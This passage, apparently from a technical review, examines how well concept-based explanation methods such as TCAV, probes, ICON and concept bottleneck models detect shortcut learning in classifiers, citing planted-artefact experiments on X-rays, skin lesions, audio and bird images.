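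Adebayo and colleagues concluded that TCAV is less prone to false alarms, because its scores did not indicate that normal models relied on the artefacts. The statistics behind this conclusion are hard to follow. By their definition, similar explanations from spurious and normal models suggest false alarms. Their test found no significant difference on this measure, yet they treat the result as reassuring. They may have compared something other than what their definition describes. The finding that TCAV seldom raises false alarms is therefore less certain than the finding that it misses blur.

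### Traces of an artefact that is not on the list

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to all three measures. The measures use different units for different kinds of explanation, so TCAV can't be compared directly with heatmaps. They also have no clear zero point. In a toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000.

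Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal model. The classifier's accuracy is the score, and 0.5 is chance. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They used 70 of each to train the classifier and the other 30 of each to test it.

The table gives results for one of the two datasets, on pictures from the class that the artefact marked. The concept method was one that extracts concepts from the model's activations, not TCAV.

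| Artefact | Heatmap, artefact absent | Concepts, artefact absent | Concepts, artefact present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Noise over the whole picture | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Explanations of clean pictures differ between spurious and normal models, though concepts carry less information about this difference than heatmaps. This qualifies Adebayo and colleagues' negative result but helps an engineer very little, because the classifier needed 140 models whose shortcut was already known, and Cardozo and colleagues note that people often cannot see the differences it uses. The concept method's list also seems to have included the artefact, so the experiment does not test what concepts reveal about an artefact that nobody thought to include.

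*Hide and Seek* (2026) is more directly relevant to that case. The researchers trained models with a shortcut in 0% to 100% of the data, in steps of 10%, and looked only at the scores of real concepts. These should shrink as the model comes to depend on the shortcut instead. With the paper's own method, the average size of the scores fell along with the model's accuracy on clean images, with a correlation of 0.85 on the CelebA portraits and 0.82 on a set of everyday scenes. A rival method based on CAVs showed the opposite relationship on CelebA, with a correlation of −0.84. Its scores jumped when the shortcut was in all the data and the model had stopped working on clean images. A drop in the scores of real concepts could thus serve as a warning, but only to someone who has a comparable model without the shortcut.

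### Simulated images and skin lesions

Rane and colleagues tested ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance among all the listed concepts, on images from a simulator called ToyBrains. The simulator draws simple shapes whose position, colour and brightness depend on variables that the researcher controls. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the images, and two of these also affected the label and so could become shortcuts. No model could respond to the other 85 concepts, but 60 of them were correlated with one of those 15.

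Because the researchers controlled the simulator, they could calculate how much of a layer's variance each concept caused. They compared these true shares with the estimates from ICON and seven other methods across 90 networks. Each audit used 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares. For example, if two concepts account for 70% and 30% of the variance and a method gives each 50%, the error is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

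At the penultimate layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative, partial R², which measures how much worse a regression predicts the layer when one concept is left out. Probes and CAVs had larger errors, but Rane and colleagues note that probe and CAV scores are not shares of variance, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale. The comparison with partial R² does not have this problem.

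ICON had no such lead at the model's final output, where its error was 0.15 and partial R² had an error of 0.14. The output shows which concepts the model relies on. Thirteen concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the label caused roughly a third to a half of the explainable variance at the penultimate layer, but only 1–2% at the output. Much of ICON's advantage is therefore in measuring what a layer encodes rather than what the model relies on. ICON also needed less data. Its error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it at the penultimate layer.

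Rane and colleagues then turned to ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions. They inserted a synthetic artefact that imitates a microscope lens into 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma pictures, and trained one network on each version. The networks used the lens to different degrees. Its presence in the test pictures was worth 0.2 percentage points of accuracy to the network trained at 10%, and 7.0 points to the one trained at 90%. When ICON examined all ten networks on the same pictures, the lens's share of the output rose from about 0% to 43%. (These shares leave out the unexplained variance, so the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses on the list add up to 100%.)

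The researchers then tested for false alarms by auditing the network that had never seen the lens. They used nine sets of pictures, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens a share of less than 1% in the last two layers on all nine sets. The linear probe's share rose with the correlation and reached 12%, about twice what the lens would get if all 18 items had equal shares. Both kinds of CAV gave the lens a high share on every set.

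They repeated the test with a timestamp, which had not appeared in any training set. They audited a network that did use the lens, and varied the correlation between timestamp and lens from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON again kept the timestamp's share below 1%. Pattern CAVs gave it about 9%, and classifier CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the auditing dataset.

### Why the studies disagree about false alarms

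Adebayo and colleagues found few false alarms from TCAV, while Rane and colleagues found many. Both studies examined models that supposedly ignored the artefact, but they differed in almost everything else:

| | Adebayo and colleagues | Rane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model ignores the artefact | Adding it changes fewer than 10% of answers | The artefact was absent from the training data |
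| Auditing dataset | 325 images per concept | 2,459 test images |
| Correlation in the auditing dataset | Not stated | 0.30–0.94 with melanoma, 0.32–0.95 with the lens |
| Sign of a false alarm | TCAV scores that suggest reliance | Any appreciable share of the total |

The correlations are probably the main reason. Rane and colleagues inserted the lens only into melanomas, so its CAV pointed partly towards melanoma, as the tag's CAV in the unbalanced X-ray example pointed partly towards the real sign of disease.

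This also explains why the CAV scores were high even at the lowest correlation. Suppose a sixth of the pictures are melanomas, which fits the reported correlations. When 10% of the melanomas have a lens, the correlation is only about 0.3, because lenses are rare. But 100% of the pictures with a lens are melanomas, compared with 15% of those without. When 90% of the melanomas have a lens, these figures are 100% and 2%. The correlation triples, but the gap between the two percentages, which tilts the CAV, grows only from 85 to 98 points. An auditor would therefore be wrong to treat a correlation of 0.3 as harmless.

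Adebayo and colleagues do not state which age groups their tagged examples came from. If they came from all ages, nothing would have made the CAV point towards "pre-puberty", and we would expect few false alarms. The parts of the hand cannot have been strongly correlated with age either, since every hand has finger joints. The choice of examples without the concept matters just as much. Nicolson and colleagues got poor results for medical concepts when they used random images as the contrast, and switched to images labelled as lacking the concept.

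The studies also use different standards. Rane and colleagues rescaled TCAV scores so that 0.5 meant no importance and both 0 and 1 meant full importance, and they did not test for statistical significance in these experiments. A significance test would probably not have removed the false alarms, because confounded CAVs tend to pass it. However, they also assumed that a network that had never seen a lens would not react to one. A network can react to something new, and a spurious score would have shown whether theirs did.

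TCAV has also raised apparent false alarms without correlation, as in Schrouff and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, so correlation cannot be the whole explanation. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) tested textures and colours on classes that seemed unrelated to them, such as a texture for "great white shark". TCAV gave a false positive in every layer tested, while the paper's own method, with a stricter significance test, gave none. The researchers could only judge by eye that the concepts were irrelevant to these classes, but the result fits the earlier point that small, stable errors in a CAV's direction can produce false alarms even with balanced examples.

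### Five pairs of sounds

All of these experiments used images. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (September 2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, applied the same design to sound. They planted shortcuts by selecting recordings instead of altering them. They trained one classifier with laughter in every clip of applause and another with laughter in none of them. They did the same for birds with wind, cars with male speech, liquids with female speech, and dogs with clocks.

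Their method doesn't need a list of concepts or access to the classifier's activations. It masks short pieces of a clip to find the moments that most affect the classifier's output, and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts and keeps those that at least three of the six models agree on.

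The researchers tested each classifier on target clips with and without the accompanying sound to see which shortcuts it had learned. Each score below is the average of how often the classifier recognised the target and how often it rejected other sounds.

| Target and planted sound | Score with the planted sound | Score without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
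| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four drops are statistically significant. The largest comes entirely from the liquid clips, because the non-liquid clips were the same in both tests. The share of liquid clips that the classifier recognised must therefore have fallen by about 54 percentage points, more than the reported drop. The dog classifier had not learned to use clocks, and the method correctly reported nothing about them.

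The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the wind only as "Continuous Sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to identify it. The evidence for the wind shortcut is also weaker than it appears from the table. The classifier trained without wind also did better on the windy bird clips (0.845 against 0.762), so nearly half of the drop may mean only that those clips were easier.

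Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted only the planted sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also returned "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". "Explosion" was a misdescription of the applause itself. The other two probably came from crowds and music in the background, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related labels and 15 had music-related ones. The researchers see such findings as a strength because they may reveal unplanted shortcuts. But they did not test whether the classifier used these sounds, which an auditor would have to do before calling them shortcuts.

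### How real shortcuts differ from planted ones

Planted shortcuts tend to be strong. Adebayo and colleagues studied only models with a spurious score above 0.85 or below 0.1. Their results do not show whether TCAV would detect the shortcut in a real model that changed its answer for 30% of patients when the tag appeared, which would be a serious fault. The skin-lesion networks cover weaker reliance, down to 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, but only for one conspicuous artefact.

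Most of the artefacts are also easy to see and name. The main exception among those tested with TCAV is the blur, which TCAV missed. Differences between scanners or in how technicians prepare images may resemble the blur more than a tag that reads "MGH".

Planted artefacts are also easy to separate from the true signal, because the researcher decides where they go. If doctors photographed a ruler mainly beside large lesions, the ruler would carry some real information, because size is a real sign of melanoma. A model could then use the ruler partly as a shortcut and partly as a stand-in for size, so there would be no single correct score for it. Natural artefacts in the ISIC pictures do correlate with the diagnosis; rulers, for instance, have a correlation of 0.18 with melanoma. That is weaker than any correlation in the tests with the lens, but it is present in both the training data and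 the auditing dataset, so researchers cannot assume that the model ignores rulers.

Researchers can make a planted test cleaner by matching the pictures with and without the target concept on other properties, but this removes the correlations between concepts that they most need to study. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) used matched controls like these and notes that they cannot reveal the main weakness of observational methods, which appears when concepts are correlated. A method can pass such a test and still fail on the data used to train real melanoma classifiers.

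Failures in tests with planted shortcuts are therefore more informative than successes. If TCAV misses a blur that changes nearly all of a model's answers, we have little reason to trust it to find a fainter one. Its success with the tag and the stripes is much weaker evidence that it would find a shortcut that affects only some patients and is hard to separate from their disease.

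## Whether a concept detector responds to its concept

A TCAV score for "car" is about cars only if the CAV behind it responds to cars. Auditors usually judge this by the CAV's accuracy on held-out pictures. But most pictures of cars also show a road, so a CAV that detected roads would do well too. Several studies have therefore tested whether a detector responds to its concept separately from whether the model uses that concept.

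### Probes trained on false positives

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) built concept detectors from examples that did not contain the concept. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object from Broden, a labelled picture collection. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing one. They trained a second probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from the original 50 negatives, and its direction is the false-positive CAV.

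The researchers tested both kinds of probe on 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without. The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy across the 148 concepts and the false-positive probes averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for a concept also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

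Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probably overstate their result when they conclude that a probe can reach high accuracy while relying entirely on spurious correlations. A false positive for "car" might show a lorry, which shares wheels and windows with cars, so some of the 74% may come from features that belong to the concept. Part of the 0.62 similarity also comes from the method, because the first probe selected the examples for the second and both used the same negatives. Still, if a probe trained without examples of the concept can reach 74%, 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has learned the concept.

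Visualizations also suggest that probes respond to things that tend to appear with their concept. Images generated to lie as far as possible along the "car" CAV contained vegetation and pieces of road. Many probes for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there means the picture was taken outdoors.

### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a CAV captures its intended concept, and they propose three kinds of measure. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after they replace the background of each test picture with a random image that lacks the concept. The segmentation score uses the outline of the object, and gives the share of the probe's positive evidence that lies inside it. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's reading moves when the picture changes but the concept stays, for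 example when they flip the picture or swap its background:

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Here v is the CAV and Δz is the change in the activation. The table gives averages over five repetitions. The last two rows are for probes that learned to mark where the object is, not just whether it is present.

| CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
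|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Outline | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Outline, same weights at every position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

With new backgrounds, the classifier probes were barely better than guessing. Some of the drop may come from the network itself, since a horse on an unrelated background may produce unusual activations. But the outline probes did better on the same pictures, so the activations contained information about the objects that the classifier probes did not use.

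The other two measures are harder to interpret. A random direction would have a robustness close to 1 but detect nothing, because an activation has thousands of numbers and a random direction would be almost perpendicular to any change in it. The segmentation score depends on the size of the object, because evidence spread evenly over the picture would score the share of the picture that the object covers. Both measures are more useful for comparing probes than for judging a single probe.

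Pattern CAVs did worst on all three alignment measures, although they came closest to the true direction in the tests by Pahde and colleagues. Those tests used inserted artefacts and birds assembled from random parts, whereas real photos of horses usually also show grass. Because a pattern CAV is based on averages, it hardly changes if one of 100 horse pictures shows no grass. A classifier can learn from such exceptions, and the classifier probes improved with more training pictures while the pattern CAVs did not.

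### Why accurate probes still pick up other features

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may give weight to an unrelated feature, such as the background, even when the concept's own features separate the examples perfectly. Common training methods look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples, so the unrelated feature only has to predict the concept among those examples.

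In the X-ray example, each activation is again (s, t), where s measures disease in the lungs and t registers the tag, but some tags are now fainter than others. The last two columns give each X-ray's distance from the boundary, which is positive on the "tag" side.

| X-ray | Activation | Distance with CAV (0, 1) | Distance with CAV (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint tag, sick | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
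| Clear tag, healthy | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 |
| No tag, healthy | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |
| No tag, sick | (1, −3) | −3 | −1.41 |

Both directions classify all four X-rays correctly. The first is the true direction of the tag, but the second leaves a wider gap between the two classes, so training produces that one. If a model's disease score is 2s, the tag gets a derivative of 1.41 and a TCAV score of 1, although the disease score does not depend on the tag. The dataset is balanced, with half of the tagged X-rays coming from sick patients, but the probe still goes wrong because the faintest tag happens to be on a sick patient. The pattern CAV is (0, 1) here, which is correct.

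Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured the size of such errors in two language models. In one experiment, Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service, using reviews in which the opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. The test used reviews that people had rewritten to reverse only the opinion of the food, which should not change a good service probe's score. Klein expressed the change in score as a percentage of the average score gap between reviews with good and bad service.

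Among probes about as accurate as the best one, the change was 54–83% of the gap in one language model and 25–63% in the other. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved scores by only 1–6%. The restaurant result is based on about 86 of the 210 pairs of reviews, because two language models acting as judges rejected the rest. But the same thing happened with short biographies, where changing only the person's gender moved a surgeon-or-nurse score by 9–42% of the gap in the first model. Nearly all of those probes were almost perfectly accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have identified the better ones.

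The training examples caused most of the problem. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews. When Klein chose training reviews in which these words were correlated with sentiment, adding or removing one moved the sentiment score by a median of 12–17% of the gap. Without such correlations in the training data, the average change was at most 8% in three of the four experiments. It remained as high as 28% for some restaurant probes, perhaps because the model itself encodes opinions of food and service in similar directions.

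### Different examples, different detectors

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the model fixed and changed the auditing dataset, which they call the probe dataset. The model sorted pictures into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103.

For each of 32 concepts, one concept activation vector (CAV) was trained on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Some of this difference may be noise, since even two CAVs trained on different halves of ADE20k would not agree perfectly. The datasets also differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

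The choice of dataset also affected other methods. One of them labels each unit of a network with the concept that best matches the places where the unit is active. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels with the two datasets, including one labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A third method explains each scene as a weighted sum of concepts. With Pascal, but not with ADE20k, "dog" was among the most important concepts for cornfields, which an auditor could easily mistake for a shortcut.

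The choice of negative examples can change what a CAV represents even when the positive examples stay the same. When Nicolson and colleagues replaced random negative images with images that lacked the medical sign, the accuracy of their skin-lesion probes rose from 50–65% to 60–75%. But CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar to each other. The blood-vessel CAVs may have represented little more than the presence of visible vessels.

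The TCAV scores still looked reasonable. Irregular structures appeared to push the model towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and did so consistently across layers. But Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores, so plausible results are poor evidence that the detectors work.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

Saying that a model recognises bathrooms by their toilets and showers assumes that it can recognise toilets and showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear probes for the concepts and comparing them with the model's own performance on the classes. They measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. For a dataset of bird species, the median was 2.3% for the concepts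 and 65.9% for the species.

The model scored 43.3% on bathrooms. The five concepts that mattered most in the explanation were "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%). For each of the ten scenes the researchers examined, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene itself.

This casts doubt on such explanations but does not refute them. A model could recognise bathrooms well by combining weak evidence from several fixtures, even if it recognises each one badly. The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while only a linear probe on top of an existing network was trained to recognise the concepts.

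In audits for shortcuts, the suspect feature is often easier to detect than the legitimate ones. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, probes for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80–90% accurate, well above those for the medical signs. If an audit finds that a model relies on rulers but not on irregular streaks, the reason may be that the probe for streaks is inaccurate. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, that a probe's failure to find bias is meaningful only if the bias is above a certain threshold of detectability.

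### Whether the concepts add up to the model's output

Even a set of good detectors can give a misleading explanation if the concepts do not account for what the model does. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested this for methods that find concept directions without labelled examples and give each concept an importance for each class. They tried to recover the model's output from the explanation alone, using a formula called a surrogate:

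predicted score for a class = sum over concepts of (importance for the class × strength in the picture)

They then compared the predictions with the model's real output in two ways. The first is the average absolute difference between the class scores. The second, which ranges from 0 to 1, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. Rane and colleagues applied the same formula to shares of variance.

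Earlier measures used more complicated surrogates. The surrogate published with a method called ICE rebuilds the activation from the concepts and feeds it to the rest of the original model. The one published with ConceptSHAP does the same, but also trains a small network to do the rebuilding. Neither uses the importances, although these are part of the explanation that people see.

Kumar and Ahuja checked all three measures on explanations of known quality. Their perfect explanation consisted of the weights of the model's last layer. They then randomised the importances, then both the importances and the directions. The table shows how often the surrogate chose the same class as the model for the two earlier measures (higher is better), and the error in the probabilities for Kumar and Ahuja's measure (lower is better).

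| Explanation | ICE measure | ConceptSHAP measure | Kumar and Ahuja's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

The ICE measure gave a perfect score to an explanation with random importances, and the ConceptSHAP measure scored a completely random explanation far above a perfect one. Only the new measure ranked the three explanations correctly.

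Kumar and Ahuja then used it to compare seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, had the lowest error (0.195). ICE had an error of 0.628. CRAFT (0.878) and ConceptSHAP (0.882) did about as badly as the random explanation, and CDISCO (0.932) did worse. Yet the surrogate for CRAFT chose the same class as the model 90.6% of the time, so a surrogate can agree with the model on the top class and still have large errors elsewhere.

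Some of these errors may come from the scale of a method's importances. If the importances are meant only to rank the concepts, multiplying by them can give poor predictions even when the ranking is right. The measure also works only for a network's last layer, and a low error would not rule out a shortcut that affects few pictures. If a tag appears on 1% of pictures, ignoring it adds at most 0.01 to the average error.

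### Checks and their costs

Balancing the examples removes the most common source of error, but it can exclude most of the data. In the hospital from the first section, the two smallest groups had 25 patients each, so a balanced set can include only 100 of the 1,000 X-rays. Balancing also corrects only for labelled features. Training both a pattern CAV and a classifier CAV on the balanced set can reveal remaining errors, because if the two disagree, at least one is wrong. The pattern CAV adds very little computation, since Wenkmann and Garreau cite a speed-up of about 46 times for the difference of averages over logistic regression.

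An auditor who cannot spare that much data can train on the unbalanced set and select the probe that does best on examples where the concept and the unwanted feature disagree. When Klein did this for the first language model, the effect of the food edits fell from 69% of the gap to 54%, and the AUROC fell by 0.012. When Klein also considered probes trained after removing the direction of the unwanted feature, the effect fell to 34%, and the AUROC fell by 0.007. Selecting probes this way requires labels for the unwanted feature, but no edited examples.

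Looking through false positives requires no labels for the confounder, so it can reveal one nobody has thought of. If a probe wrongly reports the concept in about a fifth of the images that lack it, the auditor needs about 250 such images to collect 50 false positives, and must then look through those 50. Swapping backgrounds gives a quantitative result rather than an impression, but someone has to outline the objects first, and the method does not work for properties of the whole image, such as blur or contrast.

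Comparing the CAVs with one another takes very little work and can show an auditor when to distrust a TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes in which only triangles were ever red. TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the model recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and probably did not use colour. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had a positive similarity, but not when colour and shape were independent.

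Checking against a second auditing dataset takes the most work, because few datasets have concept labels and making one means labelling thousands of pictures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) shows that concept scores can be manipulated through the example images, which is another reason for auditors to collect their own. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset that resembles the model's training data. However, a dataset that resembles it too closely will contain the same spurious correlations, so the pictures should come from the same kinds of scanner and patient but with the suspect feature balanced across the diagnoses.

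Repeating the test in several layers takes only computing time, but the results may be inconclusive. In the melanoma model, the TCAV score for "ruler" suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in a later layer. The two probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so Nicolson and colleagues had no basis for preferring either result and drew no conclusion about rulers.

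## Models that must predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores every named concept and then predicts the label from those scores alone, so an auditor can see how much each concept counts toward the prediction. Probes and CAVs are instead used to look for concepts in a model that was not trained to use them.

### From picture to concepts to label

The model has two parts. The concept detectors, usually outputs of one deep network g, turn an image x into one score per concept. The label layer f, often just a weighted sum, turns the scores into a prediction:

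prediction = f(g(x))

The training images need concept labels as well as class labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to predict the class from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once and minimises (class error) + λ × (concept error). With a very small λ, the result is close to an ordinary network.

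"Concept Bottleneck Models" (Koh et al., 2020) tested three models that first predict named concepts, then use only those concepts to predict the label. One task was grading arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. The other was identifying birds in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. On the X-rays, all three models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the pictures, the model that learned concepts and species jointly misidentified 20%, and the other two misidentified 24%.

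A person can also overwrite a concept score and see how the prediction changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee scores with the radiologists' values, the root-mean-square error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 3.

A small example shows how a suspect concept becomes visible. Suppose a model separates waterbirds from landbirds with two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and answers "waterbird" if this sum is above zero:

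1 × (webbed feet) + 3 × (water background) − 1.5

A duck on grass with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.9 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the model calls it a landbird. A robin by a pond with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 1.3, so the model calls it a waterbird. Both errors come from the weight of 3 on the background concept. An ornithologist can delete that concept, but the duck then gets 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, which is still wrong, so she also has to refit the constant. Changing it from −1.5 to −0.5 gives the duck 0.4 and the robin −0.4, and the model then classifies both correctly.

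A second model could have the same repaired weights but a webbed-feet detector that responds to water, because nearly all the web-footed birds in its training photographs were on water. The duck on grass would get a webbed-feet score of 0.1 and a total of −0.4, and the robin would get 0.9 and 0.4. Both answers would be wrong again, although the weights look correct. The ornithologist could correct this duck's score by hand, but the model would make the same mistake with the next duck on grass.

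### Scores that carry more than their concept

A detector can also be right about its concept and still pass on other information. If a detector for webbed feet gives web-footed birds 0.97 on water and 0.90 on land, both scores mean "yes", but the label layer can use the difference to tell the backgrounds apart. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task if its score reveals more about the class than the concept's true label does.

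Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards the detectors for anything that helps predict the class. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee arthritis using only one concept each. The concept's true values predicted the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so they must have relied mostly on information other than the named concept. Independently trained models did about as well as the true values.

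Leakage can occur even if the detectors never see the class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained detectors for "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two detectors' scores. Neither digit was ever present, so the network should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The scores varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and shape is related to whether a digit is odd.

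In another experiment, the class depended on three unrelated concepts, and Mahinpei and colleagues gave a joint model labels for two of them. Its AUROC was 0.999, although a model using only the true labels of those two concepts could reach at most 0.875. Information about the third concept had leaked into the model's scores for the other two. The label layer's weights also overstated one concept's importance, so leakage can distort the weights that an auditor would inspect.

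Rounding the scores to "yes" or "no" removes much of the extra information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced a suspiciously high accuracy to nearly 0.5 on data whose concepts had nothing to do with the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe the data quite well. More recent designs still leak. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that bottleneck models trained on random words score far above chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in the label-free bottleneck, which gets its concepts from a language model instead of human annotators, but none in its own design.

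Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts seldom covers everything relevant to the task. With 22 bird concepts, a model with minimal leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model, which used 500 unlabelled numbers in addition to the same 22 concepts, identified 73.3%. Its training penalized errors that remained when every concept score was set to its true value. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting point.

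This suggests the named concepts play a similar role in both models. But the second model's gain of 26 percentage points probably comes largely from the unnamed numbers, and many small weights on those could add up to a dependence on the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but sets the problem aside because ordinary networks learn them too. That is a reasonable defence of leaky models as classifiers, but it means they lose their main advantage for an auditor.

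Correcting concepts does not reliably improve such a model either. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained models with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts. Correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But when the researchers corrected them one at a time in random order, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections in 91.2% of the sequences. A second penalty reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, but a radiologist who corrects two concepts out of 50 cannot assume that the new diagnosis is better.

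### Detectors that respond to the wrong part of the picture

The detector that responded to water instead of webbed feet has a different fault, which Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) studied in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They defined a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that fully determines it, such as the tail for "white tail". A detector respects locality if nothing outside that region affects its score. They measured locality in three ways.

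The first measure, locality leakage, is about robustness and differs from the leakage described above. A search algorithm changes everything outside the region to shift the score as far as possible:

locality leakage = average over concepts of the largest |g(x′) − g(x)|, where x′ equals x inside the region

The second measure, locality intervention, compares real images that have the same true value for a concept and records the largest difference in the concept's score. The third covers part of the image and records how the score changes. Covering the concept's own region should change the score a lot, and covering an unrelated concept's region should not change it at all.

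The researchers began with simple pictures that had a triangle or a square at each of one to eight positions. The concepts were the shapes at each position, which were independent of one another, so the models had no correlation to exploit. All the models identified every shape correctly, yet the locality leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for seven-layer detectors. Deeper convolutional networks had higher leakage even with the same number of parameters, though this was not true of simpler, fully connected networks.

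They also tested on CUB and COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. The table includes two newer designs. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, and ProbCBM also represents the uncertainty about that list.

| Model and pictures | Locality leakage | Change when its own region is covered | Change when another region is covered |
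|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, shapes | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM, shapes | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| ProbCBM, shapes | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Standard, birds | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free, birds | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Standard, everyday scenes | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |

The first row shows why locality leakage alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. An adversarial search, which can produce pictures unlike any real one, could change the standard model's scores completely, but covering the wrong shape hardly affected them. The newer designs, which Raman and colleagues recommend for their lower leakage, did much worse when the wrong shape was covered.

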